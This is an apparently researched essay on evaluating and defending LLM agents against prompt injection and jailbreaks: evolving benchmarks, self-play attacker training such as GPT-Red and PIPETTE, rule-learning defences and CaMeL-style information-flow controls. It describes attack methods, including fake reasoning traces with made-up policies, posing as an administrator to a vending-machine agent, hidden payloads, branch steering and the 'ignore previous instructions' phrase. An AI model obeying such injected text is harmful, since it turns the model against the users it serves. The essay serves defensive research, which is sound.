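- It surrounds a refused task with ordinary errands, and gives an agent that got lost some hints about finding its way through the apps.
- If the task still fails, the system splits it into an innocent instruction and a hidden payload. A language model rewrites the start of the instruction after each failure, and keeps a new version only if the agent got further with it.

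The harm and the check for it stay the same throughout. The table gives attack success rates before and after this process for four of the ten models, and the average for all ten.

| Model | Original tasks | Evolved attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3% | 98.6% |
| Average of ten models | 69.6% | 85.9% |

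(The paper's abstract gives 100% for Qwen3.5-122B.) Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest attack success rate on the original tasks but only the fourth lowest against evolved attacks, so someone choosing a model by the static score would have passed over three that resisted the evolved attacks better. Some of the 16-point average increase may come from trying more often, because each original task got two attempts and the evolved attacks got a longer search.

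The benchmark also grows between releases. An agent studies the failures and writes new tasks, which must be possible in the simulator, involve a plausible victim and remain harmful when sensitive labels are removed. The code that checks for harm must return 0 for an untouched phone and 1 for a phone on which the harm has occurred. Wang and colleagues added 50 tasks this way. On the first run, 96% of them succeeded against Qwen3.5-122B and 36% to 82% succeeded against the nine other models, so the weaknesses were not unique to one model. The tasks were apparently built on Qwen3.5-122B's failures, however, so using them to rank it against the others would be unfair.

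Each release stays frozen until the next, which makes results repeatable. Because each new release keeps all the old tasks and adds new ones, old tasks can come to dominate the average. If attacks succeed in 4% of 500 old tasks and 70% of 50 new ones, the overall rate is 10%, so the owners should publish the two rates separately.

### When a score falls from 80 to 70

Suppose a defence stopped 80% of the attacks in last year's suite, and this year's version of the defence stops 70% of the attacks in this year's suite. The two scores can't show whether the defence got worse, the attacks got harder, or both.

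Keeping some old attacks in each new suite helps separate changes in the defence from changes in the attacks. Suppose each suite has 1,000 attacks, and this year's keeps 500 from last year, of which the old defence stopped 400. A new defence would score 70% if it stopped 400 of the old attacks and 300 of the new ones, or 300 of the old and 400 of the new, but only in the first case would it match the old defence on the attacks the two suites share.

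| Result this year | Old attacks stopped (of 500) | New attacks stopped (of 500) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence better, new attacks harder | 420 | 280 | 70% |
| Defence worse, new attacks slightly easier | 340 | 360 | 70% |

It also helps to run last year's defence on the new attacks. If last year's version stops 200 of the 500 and this year's stops 280, the defence has improved against new methods as well as old ones.

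American schools have had this problem. A national reading assessment in 1986 showed steep drops in scores among some pupils. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of experts concluded that changes to the test had caused the drops, though one member thought the decline was real. Ho, writing about the same assessment programme, describes an apparent paradox: measuring change requires a constant measure, but a constant measure loses touch with what pupils now learn.

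*AIR-BENCH Live* tested 14 models on both the old and the new English prompts, with the same judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model refused everything, scores were 0.06 lower on average with the new prompts. But Kimi K2's score fell by 0.19, moving it from fourth place to ninth, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose by 0.03. Subtracting 0.06 from every old score would therefore not make the two versions comparable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The study didn't measure how many harmless requests those filters would block.

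The grader has to stay the same too. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that switching the grader to another company's language model raised scores by about 11.5 points but didn't change the ranking.

A frozen core can go stale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) was able to test nine of the benchmarks it used as fixed reference points, and flagged six because they behaved differently for models from different years. If a defence's score on the core rises, the defence may have improved or its developers may have trained on the core. A fall is more reliable evidence that the defence has weakened, since neither leaks nor tuning would normally lower the score.

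### What a fixed suite can still show

Developers need a fixed suite to find out whether a change has broken something. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic, which trained a model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow hostile instructions in text the user had pasted. A fixed set of pasted attacks could catch a mistake like this, however old the attacks were. A fixed suite also lets a buyer compare defences on the same attacks, at least until developers start tuning to it.

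Like any test, a fixed suite can show that a defence is broken but not that it is sound. Damianakis and Psounis use symbols to show how a suite can overstate protection. Let *R*(*c*) be how well a defence survives the best attacker restricted to attack class *c*. A suite that covers only a subset *S* of the classes measures at best the lowest *R*(*c*) in *S*. The defence's true robustness is the lowest *R*(*c*) over all classes, which is the same or lower.

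Even a test with an adaptive attacker can greatly overstate a model's robustness. In one cited test, Gemini 3.8 Flash held out against a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% against an attacker restricted to faking parts of the conversation. The general attacker could have used the same method, so its search must have missed attacks that would have worked.

Fixed suites are better at measuring errors on legitimate requests. Legitimate users aren't trying to get past the defence, so their requests change more slowly than attacks do. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a deliberately frozen suite for prompt-injection detectors, includes harmless questions about security. It shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on familiar data and still block a large share of these questions. No adjustment to that detector's threshold would have fixed this, because it scored the questions as very likely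 to be attacks.

### Whether secrecy solves the problem

A secret suite is harder for developers to train on, but attackers who can query the product don't need it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. They had more help than most real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

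The organisers kept most of the successful attacks private. They published 95 that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Withholding the rest hinders people who would only copy a published attack. But once a company has trained on the attacks it received, they are no longer an independent test of its next model, even if they were never made public.

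## Training against an attacker that learns

After a developer has trained a model on the attacks it has collected, it needs new ones for the next model. It can pay people to write them or train another model to do so. Training an attacker is probably the strongest reply to the argument about fixed specifications, because it replaces the developer's list of attacks with a procedure that keeps producing new ones as the defence improves.

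### From altered pictures to hostile text

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. For each training picture, the developer searches for a small alteration that makes the current classifier fail, trains the classifier to label the altered picture correctly, and searches again. The alterations change as the classifier does, so the classifier can't succeed by memorising a fixed set of them. The search approximates the inner maximum of the minimax formula. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made classifiers harder to fool, but only with the kinds of alteration that developers had included in the search.

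Developers of LLM assistants can't copy the method directly. The usual search for altered pictures uses the classifier's internals to calculate how to change each pixel. An assistant alternates between writing text and using tools such as a mailbox, and He and colleagues note that this kind of calculation can't pass through a tool call. Developers can instead train a language model to write attacks and reward it when they succeed.

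### How GPT-Red learns to attack

The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it to write prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

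GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models train at the same time. If one of the defenders were the office assistant, a round of training would go like this:

1. The training system picks a task, a starting set of files and one of the defenders. Suppose the task is to summarise the morning's mail.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send invoices to an outside address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest request and the original email.
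3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. It then submits one final version, and the drafts don't count.
4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for instance by being too long or not fitting the format of an email. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system puts the final attack into the email, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
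6. The system works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A simple version of the rewards would look like this:

| What the assistant does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the invoices, with or without a summary | 1 | 0 |
| Stops work because the email looks suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the hostile line and writes the summary | 0 | 1 |

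The defender's reward in this table is *u*(1 − *a*), the formula that He and colleagues use, where *u* is 1 when the assistant completes the user's task and *a* is 1 when it carries out the attacker's. This setup differs from self-play in which the defender's reward is the attacker's with the sign flipped. The defender can't do well by blocking everything, because neither side earns anything when work stops.

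Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could see the defender's earlier replies and revise its drafts succeeded considerably more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when both had many attempts. GPT-Red can also write programs to test many variations at once. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

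Early in training, the attacker wrote crude messages telling the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the private reasoning that many language models write out before they act. It would plant a search result that seemed to contain the defender's own reasoning, including a made-up policy and the conclusion that this policy required the defender to send data somewhere. The defender then continued as if it had reached that conclusion itself. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that these attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues believe the method was new when their attacker found it, although another group discovered it independently at about the same time. A developer who trained only on a list of older attacks would have missed it.

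Two sides that keep adapting can also cycle through the same strategies, as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer and filter did. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by saving copies of the attacker and a defender at different stages and playing them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, including the old ones, so the attacker was not simply replacing old tricks with new ones. The defender also steadily improved at resisting attacks in tests it had not trained on.

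### Why one defender isn't enough

When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks, because an attacker gets more reward by repeating an attack that works than by looking for a new one. With several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it has to probe each one for weaknesses. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others.

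This solution takes a lot of compute. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) agree that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly against new targets, but point out that training GPT-Red took an amount of compute comparable to fine-tuning a frontier model. Their attacker learns without changing the underlying model. It keeps notes on which strategies worked against which models, reads them before each attack and updates them afterwards. With about ten queries per case, its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 of 21 test cases. Both a small company testing its assistant and a criminal trying to attack it could use a system like this.

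### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play. Once GPT-Red had finished learning, OpenAI used it to generate a large collection of prompt injections, which it included in the training of GPT-5.6, its next production model. GPT-5.6 therefore did not practise against an attacker that was still improving. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped to train each production model since at least GPT-5.3, so over several releases OpenAI alternated between training the attacker and training the defender.

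The table gives OpenAI's main results. Direct injections are messages in the conversation itself that try to override the developer's instructions.

| Test | GPT-5.6's result |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-Red attacks it in scenarios from outside the training data | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| The strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | Resists more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |
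| Human attacks from a 2025 competition, replayed | Resists all of them |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Resists 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The sets in the second row of the table are hard by design. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had succeeded least often and tested it on the half that had succeeded most often. It also left out every attack on agents that write software. The improvement on these sets is good evidence that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise its training attacks. But nearly half the attacks in the worst set may still have succeeded, although Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

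A low success rate for GPT-Red is impressive only if GPT-Red is a good attacker, and it seems to be. In a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, it beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people did so in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel a customer's order.

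However, GPT-Red wrote the attacks for most of these tests as well as the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. Although the test scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, it had already trained against GPT-Red's typical methods, and a different attacker might do much better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

GPT-Red had also trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6, which may explain part of the fall in its success rate. OpenAI could test this by training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measuring its success rate.

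The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so it understates what a persistent attacker could do. But OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards its products add around the model, which would presumably stop some of the attacks.

The perfect score on human attacks is the weakest evidence in the table. People wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not revise them when they failed against GPT-5.6. GPT-5 Mini also scored perfectly against a static attack, but not against Nasr and colleagues' search attack.

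All these figures come from OpenAI, which makes the model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests with the same attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other kinds of attack.

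### When a better attacker trains a worse defender

An attacker's success rate during training poorly predicts how much a defender will learn from that attacker. He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two existing attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of one user task and one attacker task. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also supplied more successful attacks for the defender to train on, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

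The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 new pairs, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. After both copies had gone through reinforcement learning, the most effective of the three succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-8B, and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy recorded examples of good behaviour. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each case. Its last column covers attacks collected with PIPETTE, the researchers' own method.

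| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings. But with only 40 pairs, the difference was 19 successes against 11 in the first row of the table and one or two successes in the others. The results support He and colleagues' cautious conclusion that a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a stronger defender, but they don't show that it usually produces a weaker one.

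He and colleagues think the attackers had come to rely on a few strategies. An attacker might learn to divert the assistant by claiming the user's task is already finished. It can then use the same trick on hundreds of other tasks, which will raise its success rate even though it has found only one weakness. A defender that trains on thousands of versions of the trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

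Developers had already tried to prevent this by rewarding attackers for variety, but they measured variety by differences in wording. RL-Hammer could earn that reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while still using the same method of attack.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE rewards the attacker for finding a new way to divert the assistant. After each successful attack, a language model writes a short explanation of how it worked, leaving out details such as account numbers. The system turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for a set of basic strategies that it can combine to reproduce all the explanations. If *X* contains the vectors, *D* contains the basic strategies and *Γ* records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation, the system minimises

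½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α* × (the sum of the absolute values in *Γ*)

The squared term is large when the strategies reproduce the explanations badly. The term with *α* is large when an explanation draws heavily on many strategies, so the system tends to describe each attack with a few of them.

When a new attack succeeds, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the known strategies explain it. The system rescales this rating to a score *S* between 0 and 1 and gives the attacker a bonus of 1 − *S*. A reworded version of an old trick should get a rating of 5, so *S* is 1 and the bonus is 0. An attack with a rating of 2 has an *S* of 0.25 and gets a bonus of 0.75. Failed attacks get no bonus, so the attacker gains nothing by writing attacks that are new but don't work. The system updates its set of strategies at regular intervals and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't get the bonus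 again by returning to an old trick.

To check whether this worked, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate collection of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's attacks also produced the most robust defender in all four rows of the table. The attackers also differed in other ways, such as how many attacks they collected, so the wider range of strategies may not explain the whole improvement.

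PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. It scores each word as well as the whole episode. To score a word, it compares how likely the model would be to write it if told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if told to obey. Suppose the assistant writes most of a good summary and then starts an email to the outsider. The outsider's address is much more likely under the instruction to obey, so it counts against the assistant, while the words of the summary do not.

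Training with the word scores and some added reasoning checks seems to preserve the model's usefulness. When not under attack, the model trained this way completed 41.2% of its tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original Llama-8B and 35.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks.

He and colleagues tested the full method with the kind of search attack Nasr and colleagues had used, allowing up to 248 attempts on each of 40 pairs.

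| Model | Attack success before PIPETTE | Attack success after PIPETTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

These are large improvements, but the attacker was fairly weak. A small language model wrote the attacks, and the researchers expect that a larger budget might achieve more. The attacker could learn from the assistant's responses but had no instructions for getting past PIPETTE specifically. It was therefore iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive, although the paper's threat model assumes that attackers know the defence. Knowing the defence might have helped, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON.

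PIPETTE also attacks only the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that the training introduces. He and colleagues leave repeated rounds of attack and training to future work, partly because an attacker that rarely succeeds against the trained model may have too few successes to learn from.

### What the developer still has to specify

An attacker in self-play chooses its own methods, but the developer still chooses the threat model, the tasks, the judge and the rewards. Attackers can try to get round each of these.

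GPT-Red's threat model lets it change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the assistant. A real outsider might send two emails that look harmless separately but mislead the assistant once it has opened both. GPT-Red would never practise this attack if each email came from a separate tool call.

OpenAI creates the tasks by adapting those it already uses to teach its models ordinary skills. This is a sensible way to keep the training in step with new skills, because a model that learns to use calendars can also practise resisting malicious calendar entries. But someone has to decide which parts of each new tool an outsider could control.

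Attackers can also exploit the judge. In one exercise, the defender had instructions not to use emoji or other special symbols. An attacker learned to ask for a reply in Chinese, because the program that checked the reply mistakenly counted Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on such cases might learn to avoid Chinese. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information.

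The rewards determine which harms the training covers. Suppose an injection makes the office assistant leave one unfavourable fact out of a summary. If the developer never made this a goal for the attacker, the attacker would get no reward for causing it, and the defender would get no practice in resisting it.

The original argument therefore applies to self-play too, but with less force. Attackers can read the paper, learn that GPT-Red changed only one tool result at a time, and try changing two. But to benefit, they need to find a route or a harm the developer left out, which is usually harder than rewording a message. The developer also has far fewer things to revise than someone who maintains a list of attacks. Training can also help outside the conditions the developer specified, as GPT-5.6's improvement on software tasks suggests.

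Even within the rules, self-play trains the defender only against attacks that the attacker finds. When the attacker's success rate falls, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A developer could choose the right objective and still end up with a weak defence because the attacker kept trying similar attacks. PISmith's results are better evidence of a poor search than of a flaw in the objective.

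### Learning from attacks after release

Developers can also keep improving a defence once people are using it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor. OpenAI planned to continue its automated attacks after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

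Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, automate the repair without retraining the model. After each task, a language model reads the full record of what the assistant did and judges whether any of it was harmful. If so, the system writes a rule describing the warning signs and the right response, and files it with related rules under a more general one. Before the next task, it looks up the most relevant rules and adds them to the assistant's instructions. If someone tricked the office assistant into sending out invoices, the system might write a rule against following payment instructions that arrive in an email.

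The researchers tested this with X-Teaming, an automated attacker that revises its jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. They compared an undefended assistant, one that stopped adding rules after the first 100 harmful requests, and one that kept adding them.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded over the whole test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23.4% |
| Rules frozen after 100 requests | 13.4% |
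| Rules still changing | 9.4% |

Most of the improvement came from rules written during the first 100 requests, though continued revision also helped. The attacker was the same throughout, so those early rules probably stayed relevant longer than they would have against attackers who changed their methods.

With a different attacker and model, 98 of 100 harmful requests succeeded without a defence, and 10 succeeded while the system was learning. The earliest requests succeeded while the system had few or no rules. The requests that still succeeded took the attacker a median of 11.5 rounds, up from 3.

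The system depends heavily on its judge, which in these tests was the same language model as the assistant. If the judge misses an attack, the system doesn't learn from it. The judge also marked some legitimate tasks as harmful, including one that required the assistant to pay an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. On a benchmark of harmless tasks, the assistant scored 66.9% without any rules, 64.7% with a frozen set of rules and 63.1% when the system kept adding more.

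An attacker might also try to corrupt the rules. Le and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false experiences in the memory of self-improving agents, with effects that lasted into later sessions. They also warn that their system may be less effective against attacks very different from those it has seen. The system writes a rule only after an attack has succeeded, so it can't learn to stop a new kind of attack until at least one has worked.

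## Specifying forbidden outcomes instead of known attacks

A rule about outcomes can stop an attack the first time anyone tries it, because the defence doesn't have to recognise the attack. The office's check on outgoing mail, for example, only has to compare each invoice's recipient with the client list.

### What a security property covers

A test result covers the attacks in the test, whereas a security property covers every attacker within stated limits. It has this form:

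for every attacker *a* in *A*, the system never produces an outcome in *B* while *a* is attacking it

Here *A* is the set of all attackers with certain abilities, and *B* is the set of forbidden outcomes. The designer must define both sets but doesn't have to list the methods an attacker might use. For a cipher such as AES, *A* contains everyone who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing power, and *B* contains every outcome in which one of them reads the message.

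Memory-safe programming languages are another example. In C, a program can read past the end of a list and return whatever the computer has stored next to it. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014, worked this way. An attacker sent a few bytes to a web server, claimed to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and asked for them all back. The server filled the rest of its reply from its own memory, which could include passwords. A language such as Java checks each read against the length of the list and stops the program if the read would go past the end. Programmers therefore don't need a catalogue of suspicious requests, though the check won't help if they have written a program that sends passwords to the wrong person.

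In computer science, a safety property is a rule that something must never happen, and a liveness property is a rule that something must eventually happen. Blocking all mail would satisfy every safety property about spam, so the designer also has to guarantee that legitimate mail is eventually delivered, which is often harder.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied this approach to LLM assistants in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

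1. A language model, the planner, reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. A second language model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no access to tools.
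4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it is as untrusted as the email.
5. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter applies a policy. In this example, the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, and the user can approve a new one.

The first three steps protect the sequence of actions, known as the control flow. A hostile email can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads it and the quarantined model can't act on it. Willison's original design had only this protection. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that a hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the assistant would write to the wrong person even though it followed the plan. The tags and policies protect against this kind of attack, which changes the data flow.

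None of these steps requires a model to tell instructions from data. Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's designers, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models still can't do this reliably.

### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an assistant completes, partly because the planner has to write the whole program before the email is read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) measured this loss with the policies switched off. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of AI agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

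The policies cost more. The table combines results from two papers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) used the 21 workplace-chat tasks in AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. Neither test included attacks.

| Tasks | Model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat (21) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
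| Chat (21) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| Chat (21) | GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Chat (21) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Banking (48 attempts) | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 18 |
| Banking (48 attempts) | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 18 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, while the paper's own system completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Developers of rival systems ran all the comparisons with policies, and an imperfect adaptation of CaMeL could have lowered its scores. Still, three separate groups found that it completed well under half of the tasks.

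Better engineering won't recover all of the loss. Garby and colleagues quote another system's developers, who observed that many of the chat tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". In the banking tests, for example, some users ask the assistant to pay a bill using details in a file, but the policy forbids payments based on untrusted files. A person could approve such a payment, though approvals take time and people make mistakes.

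Designers can also limit what an assistant can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), as quoted by Willison, recommends building agents in ways that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Companies that sell general-purpose assistants may not want that restriction. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an undated article by the security company Sophos, reports that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists.

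### An assistant that reads hostile email

Suppose the office's assistant can read mail, look up invoices and send email, and the office has approved the addresses of its 40 clients and its accountant. The assistant must not send anything to any other address without an employee's approval, no matter what mail it receives.

An outsider sends an enquiry ending with an instruction for the assistant to forward the last ten invoices. If an employee has asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan has no step that sends anything, so the invoices aren't forwarded. If the employee has asked the assistant to answer each enquiry, the plan does send email, but the outsider's address isn't on the list, so the interpreter pauses for confirmation.

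The outsider can translate the line into Zulu, imitate the model's private reasoning or try a million versions, but the interpreter checks the recipient against the list whatever the wording. Nasr and colleagues' search attack kept the most promising attempts and improved them, which doesn't work here because no wording gets closer to success than another. The outsider needs a different kind of attack, and several are still possible.

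The easiest attack is probably to cause a false summary. The quarantined model has to read the hostile email to summarise it, so the email can make it leave out a complaint or falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant sends nothing to the outsider, but the employee may then pay the wrong account.

A dishonest client, already on the approved list, might trick the quarantined model into choosing another client's invoice. The office can prevent this by using CaMeL's tags to record who may read each invoice. The property would then cover pairs of documents and readers instead of addresses alone.

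An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the assistant takes. If the plan is to refund any client who reports an overcharge, a client can get a refund by falsely reporting one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can choose between branches the planner wrote but can't add a new one.

Finally, the employee may let an email's sender control the assistant by asking it to do whatever the email says. In one of Garby and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a file. With CaMeL's policies off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the assistant did. Planning was still separate from reading, since the planner had never read the file, but this separation gave no protection.

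### Proofs, exceptions and liveness

CaMeL's designers didn't prove that its data tracking is sound, and they called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues supply a proof for a programming language they designed for AI agents. Their theorem establishes noninterference, which means that if an agent runs twice with the same public information but different secrets, someone who sees only the public outputs can't tell the runs apart. Language models choose words partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the outputs. One version holds for any untrusted inputs the attacker chooses, though it doesn't rule out learning something from whether the program finishes.

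With GPT-5.2, their agent succeeded in 36 of 48 banking attempts, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. One reason is that their agent's planner can make exceptions. Before the agent reads any outside data, the planner can declare that certain untrusted values may go into a trusted action. Across three models, the agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

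Removing the exceptions blocked that attack, but successful attempts with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30. A rule based on where data comes from can't distinguish the bill the user meant from one an attacker put in the same file.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the plan runs. Suppose a company forbids disconnecting a computer from its network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of its possible paths and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planner uses that path to repair the plan.

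CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, such as that every open incident ticket eventually gets closed. The office could require that each enquiry either gets a reply or reaches an employee, so that the assistant couldn't satisfy its rules by doing nothing. The check would confirm that the plan contains a reply, but not that the reply is any good. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans, because it treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times.

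### When nobody can define the harm

CaMeL's policies work because the office can specify exactly what it wants to prevent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, object that many language-model tasks lack an exact definition of what to prevent. "Harmful" has no formal definition, whereas a wrong label on a slightly altered picture is easy to specify. The attacker can also write any prompt and, if the model's weights are available, retrain the model.

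Using a language-model judge to define forbidden outcomes makes the definition circular. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same judge to reject any answer it considers unsafe, and would then get a perfect score even if attackers could easily fool the judge. It can also be unclear whether an attack has succeeded, for example when the prompt already contains the harmful text. And if an attacker splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, no single answer looks like a forbidden outcome.

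Some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier has to recognise guacamole in the right pictures and not in others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, so it is still hard to define what the chatbot must never do.

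Their point about definitions is more damaging to this approach than their point about unlimited attacks. Unlimited attacks are a serious problem for a filter that judges each input, but much less so for a check on outgoing addresses, which ignores the input. But without a definition of the harm, no one can specify what the check should block. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one on CaMeL. The two papers are compatible because the goal of a prompt injection is often clear.

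The table compares several tasks by how well someone can state the forbidden outcome.

| Task | Forbidden outcome | How well anyone can state it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption | Someone without the key reads the message | Exactly |
| Memory safety | The program reads outside its own data | Exactly |
| Protecting invoices | An invoice goes to someone not cleared to read it | Exactly, once the office has listed the readers |
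| Stopping ransomware | A program makes files unusable against the owner's wishes | Partly, since owners also encrypt files themselves |
| Filtering spam | Unwanted mail reaches the inbox | Poorly, since people want different mail |
| Summarising mail | The summary misleads the reader | Poorly, since someone has to decide what matters |
| Resisting jailbreaks | An answer gives real help with a serious crime | Poorly, and even experts may disagree |

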